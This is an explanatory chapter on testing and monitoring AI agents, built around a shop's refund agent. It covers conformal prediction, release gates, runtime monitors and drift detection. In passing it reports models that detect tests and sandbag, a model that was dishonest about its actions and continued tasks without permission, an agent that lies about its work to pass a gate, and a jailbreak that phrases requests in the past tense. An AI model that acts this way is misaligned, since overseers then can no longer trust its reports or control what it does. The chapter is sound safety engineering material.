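2. For each request, the shop calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the true reason. A high score means that the agent was badly wrong.
3. The shop sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as its threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new request, the shop keeps every reason with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every reason with a probability of at least 15%.

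If the agent assigns a probability of 60% to damaged goods, 30% to wrong item, 6% to wrong size and 4% to a change of mind, the set contains damaged goods and wrong item. The agent could then ask the customer which of the two was the reason.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranking. If the new request comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are in order. It therefore has at least a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900, and whenever it is, the set includes the true reason. In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

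P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

This holds no matter how poor the agent is or what pattern its errors follow. A poor agent produces larger sets, and a set that contains all four reasons is always correct but doesn't help the shop narrow them down. Stricter guarantees need more data. To match its limit of one failure per 1,000, the shop would need at least 999 checked cases, and with exactly 999 its threshold would be the worst score among them.

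The 90% is an average over requests and over the possible samples of past cases. With this sample of 999, the true figure would usually be between 88% and 92%. It could also differ greatly between kinds of request. Suppose 90% of orders are domestic, and their sets contain the true reason 95% of the time. If the figure for foreign orders is only 45%, the overall figure is still 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though it is of no use to customers abroad.

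The shop could fix this by calculating a separate threshold for foreign orders if it had enough checked cases and knew that the distinction mattered, but it can't do this for every possible kind of request. The guarantee also doesn't apply specifically to sets that contain just one reason. The agent would act alone in those cases, and it could be wrong in more than 10% of them.

The ranking argument also fails if new requests differ from old ones. If the shop expanded and foreign orders grew from a tenth to half of the total, the same thresholds would produce correct sets only 70% of the time. Researchers have devised corrections for some changes, but these require information about what has changed. Conformal prediction therefore gives a rigorous guarantee for cases like the old ones, but does not establish whether the next case is like them.

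### The gap between tests and real use

Every method described so far relies on test results, so the strongest objection to all of them is evidence that tests are often poor predictors of how a system performs in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, reviews this evidence and calls the problem an *evaluation gap*.

Part of the gap comes from tests that don't measure what they are meant to. In multiple-choice tests, for example, a model may find the right answer through a shortcut that would not work elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues found similar problems when they applied their scales to 20 benchmarks. One benchmark meant to test medical calculation mostly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text.

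Bengio and colleagues also describe failures that occurred despite good benchmark scores. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more sympathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another study, a review of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous medical answers. A predictor trained only on benchmark results would have been unlikely to predict either problem.

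Developers also can't test for every use people will find. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

These examples show that a predictor's accuracy on a benchmark can't be taken as its accuracy in use, but they don't rule out useful prediction. The warmer models changed after their developers retrained them, and a test that included upset or mistaken users might have caught the difference. Developers can narrow the gap between benchmark accuracy and accuracy in use by making tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes this approach.

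### Models that recognise tests

Realistic tests are harder to build when a model can detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently as a result. In some experiments, models have deliberately performed below their ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's system card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

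A model that recognises some tests may behave just as well when it doesn't recognise one, but the tester can no longer assume this. Suppose the refund agent recognises nine tests in ten and never pays a forbidden refund in those, but behaves in the tenth as it does with customers. Its failure rate in tests would be a tenth of its rate in real use. The 2,995 clean tests that seemed to support a limit of one failure per 1,000 would then support only one per 100. If the agent recognised every test, no number of tests would show how it behaves with customers.

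Whether a model recognises a test affects some failures much more than others. An agent that misreads a blurred photograph of a receipt will probably misread it either way. Recognition matters most for behaviour a model can hold back, such as breaking a rule to finish a task faster. Jones and colleagues' forecasts would be most valuable for these failures, but the forecasts depend on the model behaving the same way in testing and in deployment.

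### Where the disagreement now lies

The experiments refute the broad claim that people can't predict a system they don't understand. Zhou and colleagues' predictors did much better than chance on unseen benchmarks, without access to the models' inner workings. The sceptics are right that no one can foresee everything a language model will do, and that people's sense of what is easy is a poor guide to where it will fail. Bailey's moral objection is also partly right, because a predictor can estimate how often a system will break a rule only after people have agreed on the rule.

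The remaining dispute is about unfamiliar conditions and rare, serious failures. Supporters of prediction have not yet shown that their methods work for agents in daily use, where tools, customers and models keep changing. To show this, they would have to record their predictions before release and compare them with what happened afterwards. Until then, the shop could reasonably use a predictor to choose which requests a clerk sees, but the payment program would still need to block late refunds that nobody predicted.

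## Quality gates before release

A *quality gate* lets a system or an update, such as a new version of the refund agent, move to the next stage only if its test results reach a threshold that the team chose beforehand. Gates for ordinary software often require a pass on every test, which doesn't work for an agent whose results vary. An agent that handles 97% of requests correctly would pass all 200 tests in a set only about once in 440 attempts.

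A gate for such a system has five parts, which the shop might choose as follows:

- *Test set*: 200 past requests, sampled according to the operational profile, each with an answer that two clerks agree on.
- *Metric*: the share of requests that the agent handles correctly, with the right decision and no false statements to the customer.
- *Threshold*: 95%, so the agent may fail at most ten tests.
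- *Repeats*: one run per test.
- *Override*: the head of customer service may release a version that fails, but has to record the reason. The developer who built it may not.

The 95% threshold covers every kind of mistake, most of which a clerk can correct. The threshold is far too lenient for forbidden refunds, where the shop's limit is one per 1,000 requests. The shop could also block any version that pays a forbidden refund during the 200 tests, but an agent that paid one per 100 requests would still pass 13% of the time. The shop needs the much longer failure-free run calculated earlier as evidence that an agent meets the limit.

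### How often a gate gets it wrong

If the agent handles each request correctly with probability s, independently of the others, its chance of passing is the probability of ten failures or fewer:

P(pass) = Σ C(200, k) · (1 − s)ᵏ · s²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 10

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tests fail. The table gives the chance of passing this gate and two larger ones with the same 95% threshold:

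| True success rate | 200 tests | 500 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 93% | 17% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 58% | 55% | 54% |
| 97% | 96% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

With 200 tests, the gate passes an agent with a true pass rate of 93% about one time in six and blocks an agent with a true pass rate of 97% about one time in 25. More tests make both mistakes rarer. But an agent with a true rate of exactly 95% passes slightly more than half the time in all three columns, so a score of 95% is weak evidence that the true rate is at least 95%.

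For stronger evidence, the shop has to require a higher score. If it requires 196 correct answers out of 200, an agent that is 95% accurate passes only 3% of the time, but one that is 97% accurate passes just 28% of the time. With 1,000 tests, the shop could require 962 correct answers. The 95% agent would then pass 4% of the time and the 97% agent 94% of the time.

Running 1,000 different tests gives more evidence than running each of the 200 tests five times, because the repeats reveal no new failures if the agent always fails on the same requests.

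### Retries and tuning

Suppose an agent at 93% fails the gate, and the developer tries again with a new sample of 200 requests. Each attempt has a 17% chance of passing, so the agent has a 60% chance of passing within five attempts and 84% within ten. A manager who sees only the final pass would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

Rerunning only the failed tests weakens the gate even more. Suppose the gate reruns each failed test once and counts a success as a pass. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every request then passes each test with probability 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and gets through the gate about four times in five. Repeats are safe if the shop fixes their number in advance and counts every result.

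Tuning on the test set causes a similar problem. An agent at 93% fails about 14 of the 200 tests. A developer could read those 14 requests and add an instruction for each one to the prompt. The agent might then score 100%, although it would do hardly any better on new requests.

The developer can cause the same problem without reading the tests, by trying 20 prompts and keeping the one with the best score. If all 20 have a true rate of 93% and their scores vary independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes. The real chance is lower because scores on the same requests tend to rise and fall together, but the best score still overstates how good that prompt is. Developers should therefore tune on one set of requests and keep another for the gate. Each attempt at the gate reveals a little about the hidden set, so the shop has to replace the hidden requests from time to time.

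### When the prompt, model or a tool changes

If a developer tells the agent to apologise to customers whose goods arrived late, the agent might also start paying more refunds to people who complain, so the shop should run the whole test set, not only the requests about late deliveries. It should also compare the old and new versions test by test, because a new prompt that fixes six tests and breaks six others leaves the score unchanged. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance* that a prompt change can improve accuracy on 90% of cases and cause new failures in the other 10%.

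Some results will change by chance. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on every request, two runs of the same version will have different results on about 19 of the 200 tests. The shop therefore needs to run the old version more than once to learn how much its results normally vary. The shop can then read the tests that got worse. If most of them involve late deliveries, the new instruction is probably the cause.

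A new model version can change the agent's behaviour on any request, so the shop has to rerun the full set and the separate tests for forbidden refunds. If an AI judge grades the replies, a new version of the judge also changes the gate, so a clerk should check its grades again. Badagi and colleagues point out that model hosts can update models without notice. The shop should use a fixed version if the provider offers one, and run the gate regularly even when its own developers have changed nothing.

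Changes to tools can be harder to catch. Suppose the order database starts writing the month before the day. The agent might then read a delivery on 3 April as 4 March and refuse a valid refund. Testers often save time by replaying stored replies from a tool, but those replies would still have the old date format and the agent would pass, so the gate has to test the agent with the new version of the database.

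### Reducing risk instead of certifying correctness

Badagi and colleagues at the software consultancy Thoughtworks argue that testers can't certify an AI system as correct and should aim to reduce risk instead. In their view, tests should narrow the range of likely behaviour, set limits beyond which nobody should deploy the system, and build confidence over time. A single check at release can't do this, so every change to the code, prompt or model should trigger a new evaluation.

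There is good evidence for the premises of this argument. Rabanser and colleagues measured how much agents vary between runs, and Zhao cites a study in which ChatGPT's behaviour changed within months. The recommendations, however, are mostly professional advice. For example, Badagi and colleagues sort failures into 15 types and tests into five layers. These categories organise the work and may help a team find gaps, but they are not experimental findings. Badagi and colleagues also assert in their summary, without figures, that the costs of poor evaluation consistently exceed the investment that would have prevented them.

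The contrast between AI systems and conventional software is less sharp than Badagi and colleagues suggest. They describe a passing test suite for a conventional program as proof of correctness under the tested conditions. The program could still fail on any untested input, which is why Littlewood and Strigini express the reliability of conventional software as a probability too. Some parts of an AI system, such as the shop's payment program, can also still be certified.

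Badagi and colleagues regard one passing run as weak evidence and consistently high scores over several weeks as strong evidence, which is reasonable only if the tests actually run.

### A gate that passed on checks it never ran

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that passed for about two weeks while some of its checks did not run. The gate guarded software that looks for particular conditions in stored sensor readings. One database was not ready in the test environment, so every check that needed it stopped with an error. On the run that Jeon examined, the gate ran neither of its two false-alarm checks and only six of its eight consistency checks. It reported a pass after 48 seconds, finishing that quickly partly because it had skipped so much of the work.

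Two rules decided whether the gate passed, and both passed when no check produced a result. The first counted the failures among the checks that had produced a result and passed if there were none. With no results, there were no failures to count. The second combined the results into a single true-or-false answer and blocked the release only if the answer was false. When no checks ran, the combined answer was a marker meaning "no answer" rather than false, so the release wasn't blocked.

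Earlier steps had recorded the problem without stopping the release. The set-up step turned the database error into a warning, and the software marked the affected checks as unavailable. Each step worked as intended, but none compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run.

The refund agent's gate could fail in the same way. Suppose 40 of the 200 tests time out and the agent passes 155 of the other 160. A gate that ignores missing results scores the agent at 97% and approves it, although it passed 77.5% of the full test set. Long, complicated requests are the most likely to time out, so the missing tests may be the hardest.

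Jeon describes a repair that adds a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The gate now uses the list of checks to work out how many should run, and reports this number beside the number that did. The repaired gate failed immediately, with the same six of eight checks, and passed again only once all eight ran. Jeon also recommends testing every gate with a case in which nothing runs.

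The repair does not establish that the checks are effective. Separate work on the same system found a detector that came within 0.000177 percentage points of failing to raise its alarm. If the detector had failed, the repaired gate would still have passed.

Jeon then describes eight similar mistakes. Two come from open-source projects, LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models, and vLLM, which runs the models.

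| Evidence | Mistaken conclusion | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| A code comment about unlabelled rows in one database | Another database contained such rows too | It had none among 124,432 rows |
| A search for one way of writing a label | The resulting list of labels was complete | Two labels were missing |
| A file that declared a table with 3 columns | The live table matched the file | The live table had 8 columns |
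| Backup files with a plausible size and the right checksum | The backups would work | None would load |
| The order of four rows in one report | The order was a property of the data | The rows were tied, so their order was arbitrary |
| A stored setting for how long LiteLLM keeps cached data | LiteLLM applied the setting | Some of its data still expired after the default 60 seconds |
| A code repository whose latest version contained no sensitive terms | The terms were gone | An earlier version still contained them |
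| vLLM's count of free cache slots | The slots were available | The count reached 15,692 for a cache of 8,192 |

Jeon traces all nine cases to people or programs treating a description of a system as evidence of its actual state. The remedy is to check the system itself, for example by restoring a backup instead of only inspecting the file. A single query, command or comparison would have exposed seven of the nine mistakes.

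These cases show that the error occurs in unrelated systems, but not how common it is. Jeon found both open-source cases while looking for this pattern and did not count the systems without it. Jeon also argues that the mistakes reveal a structure, because all nine overstate the evidence. The way the cases were found weakens that argument, since someone who looks for overstated conclusions will mostly find them. Readers can inspect the two open-source cases, but the system behind the release gate is anonymous.

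The proposed remedy for gates needs less supporting evidence because any team can try it on its own gate in a few minutes. Jeon knew about the problem but still counts 11 repetitions of the error during work on the paper, including one in a checking tool that reported a pass after scanning no files.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, because of the model's test results. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, according to Zeff (2026) in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. But it did worse than its predecessor on two aspects of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it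 continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release and would work on making future models safer.

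An agent can also undermine a gate by lying about what it has done. If the refund agent claims to have looked up an order when it hasn't, a gate that relies on the agent's account will record a success. The gate should check the database log instead.

The decision is good evidence that a safety gate can stop a more capable product shortly before its launch, but it reveals little about the gate's error rates. Jain's statement includes no score, threshold or number of tests, so outsiders can't calculate how often a model with the same faults would pass.

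Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also allow quality to decline gradually. If each version is allowed to score one percentage point lower than the last, the score can fall five points over five updates. A fixed minimum score prevents this, and a developer can raise it if it proves too low. OpenAI reports that it strengthened its alignment thresholds after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

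Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for it. The objection concerns the override rule, since a company that sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and can overrule the result is limited mainly by its own restraint.

### Agreeing on changes with a regulator

Makers of medical devices in the United States generally need a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers of AI devices, who often want to retrain them. Under a law passed in December 2022, a maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without another submission.

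According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, a plan should have three parts:

- *Description of modifications*: the specific changes that the maker plans, and how the device should perform after them.
- *Modification protocol*: how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance criteria that it sets in advance.
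- *Impact assessment*: the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and wants to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The description would name the scanner and might require the software to find at least 92% of pneumonia cases. The protocol would explain where the new images come from, how the company will test the software and what it will do if the software finds only 91%. The impact assessment would consider whether retraining could make the software worse on older scanners, a risk the company could reduce by testing on those too.

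The company could not use the plan to make the software look for lung cancer as well. As Healthcare Dive explains, changes must stay within the device's intended use.

The plan makes it harder to choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results. To guard against tuning on the test set, the FDA also wants test data to be independent of the training and tuning data, and generally to come from different sites.

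Makers can bring some devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version that existed before any changes under that plan, so a series of slightly worse updates can't lower the standard for later devices.

Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main review routes. Makers and the regulator can evidently agree on such plans, but this does not show that the updated devices perform well. A plan also works only for changes that the maker can foresee and control. If a device depended on a language model that another company hosted and updated without notice, the maker could not run its protocol before the update affected patients.

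## Runtime monitoring and observability

A quality gate evaluates a version of the refund agent before customers use it. A *runtime monitor* observes the released version and raises an alarm or intervenes when the agent breaks a rule. It can check every case as it happens, including kinds nobody thought to test, and its builders don't need to understand how the agent works.

### Three possible verdicts

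*Runtime verification* is the formal study of such monitors. The monitor reads a *trace*, the recorded sequence of a system's events, one event at a time. After each event it returns a verdict of "violated", "satisfied" or "not yet known". *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes the classical version, in which the first two verdicts are final. The monitor returns "violated" only if every possible continuation of the trace would break the rule, and "satisfied" only if every continuation would obey it.

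Suppose the shop forbids the agent to pay a refund before looking up the order. While the agent is reading the customer's message, the verdict is "not yet known". It becomes "satisfied" if the agent looks up the order next, or "violated" if the agent pays first. Either verdict is final, so looking up the order after paying doesn't change it.

Many rules allow only one of the definite verdicts, and some allow neither:

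| Rule | Can the monitor report a violation? | Can it report that the rule is satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays more than the price of an order | Yes, at the first excessive payment | No, because the next payment might be excessive |
| The agent eventually replies to this customer | No, because a reply might still come | Yes, when the reply goes out |
| The agent eventually replies to every customer, with no end to the customers | No | No |
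| A clerk eventually reviews the case, or every payment stays below $100 | No, because a clerk might still review it | Yes, when a clerk reviews it |

The payment limit is a *safety property*, which means that every violation shows up after finitely many events. The rule about replying to one customer is a *co-safety property*, which means that every fulfillment shows up after finitely many events. A monitor cannot determine from a finite trace whether the agent satisfies the rule about replying to every customer. If the shop adds a 48-hour deadline, the monitor can report a violation as soon as 48 hours have passed without a reply.

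A monitor is also limited by what it can observe. In one of Bollig's examples, faulty and sound runs produce the same observations, so no monitor can tell them apart. The shop would have this problem if its monitor recorded only the agent's messages, because an agent that invents the details of an order can write the same message as one that looked them up. In another example, every fault eventually becomes visible, but there is no limit on how long that takes.

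Monitors can detect warning signs as well as failures. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians and should therefore stay at least a metre away from them. If one car keeps breaking the one-metre rule, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet breaks it too often, the design or the safety argument probably has a flaw, and engineers can look for it before anyone is hurt.

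### Guards that can overrule a learned component

A monitor that can intervene is often called a *guard*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the *Simplex architecture* for vehicles and robots. In this design, a learned controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when a monitor detects danger. The safety claim then depends on the monitor and the simpler controller, so the learned controller can be arbitrarily complex.

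A runtime guard works best when it can get the information it needs without AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the aircraft, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Designers can sometimes change a project to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track instead of a road shared with cars and pedestrians.

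A self-driving car on a public road is harder to guard. Engineers can write equations for how vehicles move and stop, and a conventional program can use them to check each planned manoeuvre. But the program also needs data on what is on the road, which usually comes from neural networks that interpret cameras and other sensors. If the networks miss a pedestrian, the program may approve a manoeuvre that hits her.

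Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification:

| Seconds before impact | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other |
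| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Bicycle |

Because of these changes, the software never determined her path. A guard relying on the same software would have had no path to check. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this car combined its sensor data particularly poorly and that newer methods are better, but nobody yet knows how to assure those methods either.

Guards that don't use AI have a different weakness in that their interventions are crude. A simple radar may make the car brake hard for a cardboard box. Emergency braking can't deal with every hazard either. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. The main driving system also has to avoid some safe manoeuvres because they would set off the brakes.

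Nuclear power plants compensate for crude guards with layers of protection. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds while it keeps running, and a shutdown system stops it if safety limits are exceeded. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's strict safety target. The limitation system makes shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive, rarer. A car could have a similar middle layer that uses AI to notice the box early and change lanes. Weak evidence is enough for this layer as long as the emergency brake can handle whatever the layer misses. The car would still depend on AI to avoid a sideways collision, which the brake can't prevent.

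The shop's payment program is the stronger kind of guard because it needs only the recorded delivery date to block a late refund. If the shop started refunding broken goods, a guard might have to judge whether a photograph showed a broken vase, and it could make the same mistakes as the agent. A simpler guard could limit how much the agent may pay based on a photograph.

### Why most alarms are false

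Suppose the shop adds a monitor that reads finished cases and flags refunds that the policy seems to forbid. The monitor catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good cases. If the agent fails once per 1,000 requests, a week of 10,000 requests contains 10 failures and 9,990 good cases. On average, the monitor flags 9.5 of the failures and about 100 of the good cases, so fewer than 10 of the roughly 110 alarms that week are real.

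In general, if the agent fails at rate p, and the monitor catches a share r of failures and wrongly flags a share f of good cases, the share of alarms that are real is:

rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

For the shop this is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9%. The result depends heavily on how often the agent fails:

| Agent's failure rate | Real alarms per week | False alarms per week | Share of alarms that are real |
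|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | 100 | 1% |

As the agent improves, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Clerks who find nothing wrong in 99 out of 100 alarms may stop reading them carefully. If the agent fails in one case per 1,000, at least half of the alarms will be real only if the monitor wrongly flags no more than about one good case in 1,000.

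The monitor may still be worth having. If a clerk needs five minutes per case, checking 110 alarms takes about nine hours a week, while checking all 10,000 requests would take more than 800. But the shop shouldn't let the monitor refuse refunds by itself, because it would turn away about 100 customers with valid claims to stop fewer than 10 forbidden payments. Holding each flagged payment until a clerk has checked it does much less harm.

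The shop also has to establish that the monitor catches 95% of failures. The alarms can't show this, because a missed failure doesn't raise one. Checking a random sample of the unflagged cases would be very slow, since only about one in 20,000 of them is a missed failure. It is quicker to give the monitor copies of known forbidden refunds and count how many it flags.

Monitors in published experiments are much weaker than this imaginary one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied silent failures, in which an agent stops before finishing the task but reports no error and replies fluently. They used 660 runs of simulated airline and retail service, of which 596 had failed. A language model asked to judge whether each run had succeeded called 99% of them failures. Ranking the runs by the probability of failure it assigned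 gave an AUROC of 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. They also cite a study of five AI judges and five ways of prompting them, in which no combination scored above 0.65.

The best single monitor tested reads the agent's internal state instead of its words. It records the activity of the agent's neurons just before each step, measures how far this is from the average in successful runs, and scores the whole run by its most unusual step. It needs no examples of failure and had an AUROC of 0.79. A similar test had an AUROC of only 0.62 on failures that did not produce even a tool error.

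If the scores for good and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.79 that wrongly flags 10% of good runs catches about 44% of failures. In the shop, that would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week and four real ones. Naagarajan and Streif reasonably conclude that such monitors should rank runs for human review, not replace it. Users of hosted models couldn't run this monitor because it needs access to the model's inner workings.

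A monitor that compared only the text of each run with that of successful runs was less dependable. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when a different language model played the customer. A monitor that does well on simulated customers may therefore do badly on real ones.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

The shop could try to catch the remaining failures by adding a second monitor with the same accuracy and investigating every case that either one flags. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, both miss a failure only 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. Undetected forbidden refunds would then fall from one every two weeks to about one every 40 weeks, but false alarms would rise to about 200 a week.

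Now suppose that neither monitor can detect 4% of the failures, perhaps because the customer has sent a forged delivery notice that neither can check. Each monitor still misses 5% of failures, but together they now miss just over 4%. One forbidden refund gets through about every two and a half weeks, so the shop has doubled its false alarms to catch very few additional failures.

The shop could instead investigate only the cases that both monitors flag. If the monitors made mistakes independently, this would cut false alarms to about one a week and still catch nine of the ten failures. But both may well flag an unusual but valid request. If one monitor also raises half of the other's false alarms, about 50 a week would remain.

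Monitors are least likely to fail independently when they are built on the same model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that shared a model tended to fail together, so engineers could not simply multiply their failure rates. Using different models helps, but they can still all fail on the same hard cases, as programs written by separate teams can. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that tests can support modest confidence in independence or reveal that it is missing. The shop would probably gain more from a monitor that uses different information, such as the carrier's own delivery records, than from a second monitor that reads the same messages.

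### Detecting drift

*Drift* is a change in the inputs, tools, model or world that happens after release and weakens earlier evidence. Each case may look normal on its own, so a drift detector compares a recent group of cases with a reference group from a period when the agent was known to work well.

Inputs are the easiest to compare. If 10% of requests normally concern foreign orders, chance alone moves the figure for a week of 10,000 requests by about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 11% would stand out. For a quantity such as order price, the shop could use the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which finds the share of orders at or below each price in both groups and measures the largest difference between the two shares.

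These tests are quick because they don't require anyone to know the right decisions, but they can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. A rush of Christmas gifts may set off an alarm even though the agent handles gifts well. If the shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, many of the right answers change, but the requests may look the same as before. Testing many features also produces false alarms. A shop that tests 20 features every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect one a week.

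Comparing error rates is more direct. Suppose a clerk checks a random 200 cases every week, and the agent normally makes a mistake of some kind in 3% of them, or about six. The shop chooses a number of mistakes that will raise an alarm. The table shows what happens if the error rate stays at 3%, and how quickly the shop notices if it doubles to 6%:

| Mistakes that raise an alarm | False alarms at 3% | Average number of weekly checks to detect 6% |
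|---|---|---|
| 10 | One every 12 weeks | 1.3 |
| 12 | One a year | 1.8 |
| 14 | One every 6 years | 3.2 |

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. The shop can improve both only by checking more cases or by using the results better, for example with a *cumulative sum*, which adds up small excesses over time. Each week the shop adds the number of mistakes above eight to a running total, or subtracts any shortfall, and never lets the total fall below zero. Weekly counts of 9, 10, 9, 11 and 10 would never reach a threshold of 12, but they raise the total to 9. The shop still has to choose the total that raises an alarm, which involves the same tradeoff between delay and false alarms.

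Standard tests also assume that cases are independent, but Pan and colleagues warn that cases in a data stream often aren't. One faulty batch of kettles could bring in 50 similar requests in a week, and if the agent mishandles one, it may mishandle them all. The shop's error rate would then swing widely without any lasting change.

Detection takes longer when the correct answers arrive late. If the shop relied on disputes that take six weeks to settle, a threshold of 12 would detect the doubled error rate after almost eight weeks on average, even with the same number of checked cases. By then the agent would have made more than 2,000 additional mistakes. Recent weeks would also look better than they were, because most of their disputes would still be open. Disputes are also a biased sample, because customers complain when they are wrongly denied a refund but rarely when they are wrongly paid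 one.

Having a clerk promptly check a random sample avoids these problems, except when failures are rare. If one request per 1,000 led to a forbidden refund, a clerk checking 200 cases a week would find about five in half a year. If the rate doubled, the clerk would find about ten, so the shop could take months to notice the change. For these failures, the shop needs the quicker signals as well. For example, if foreign orders rose unusually, the clerk could check 500 of them straight away.

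### What a trace should record

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to work out what happened. *Observability* is how far people can reconstruct a system's behaviour from the records it leaves. Suppose the refund agent has paid a customer who wrote on day 45. If the shop kept only the agent's replies, nobody could tell whether it misread the current policy or correctly applied last year's. A more useful trace would include:

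- *Inputs*: the customer's message, the agent's instructions and the documents it retrieved.
- *Tool calls*: each tool the agent used, the details it sent, the reply and any error.
- *Permissions*: what the agent was allowed to do at each step, and who had authorised it.
- *Versions*: the model, prompt, policy and tools in use at the time.
- *Outcome*: what the agent changed in the shop's records, and any later correction.

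The trace may also contain *visible reasoning*, the text in which many models work through a problem before they act. Visible reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests by the UK AI Security Institute indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. The shop should therefore give more weight to records that the agent doesn't write, such as the payment log.

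Companies often combine models, tools and monitoring software from different suppliers, which is easier if they all record events in the same format. The open-source project OpenTelemetry is developing a shared format whose basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* define spans for model calls and agent actions. They also cover the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

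The format is still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions in five successive versions, including tool call details, evaluation results, and document retrieval. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Field names can also change between versions. For example, the field for the model provider changed from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". A monitor that searched for the old name would find nothing in newer traces, and if it then reported no problems, it would fail in the same way as the release gate that passed without running its checks.

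### Finding the step that went wrong

A full trace can be very long, so researchers have tried using language models to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If the refund agent opens the wrong policy at step 3 and then pays the refund at step 8, the decisive error is step 3, because correcting it would have prevented the payment.

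Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or almost half an hour per failure, finding the decisive errors, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. The researchers then had language models look for the error by reading the whole trace at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

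Part of the difficulty was that these traces recorded only what the agents had written, not the information they had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the 184 failures impossible to diagnose reliably. They collected 220 new failures with complete traces and measured how accuracy changed when they removed some of the information:

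| Information available | Correct agent or component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| Complete trace, with the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

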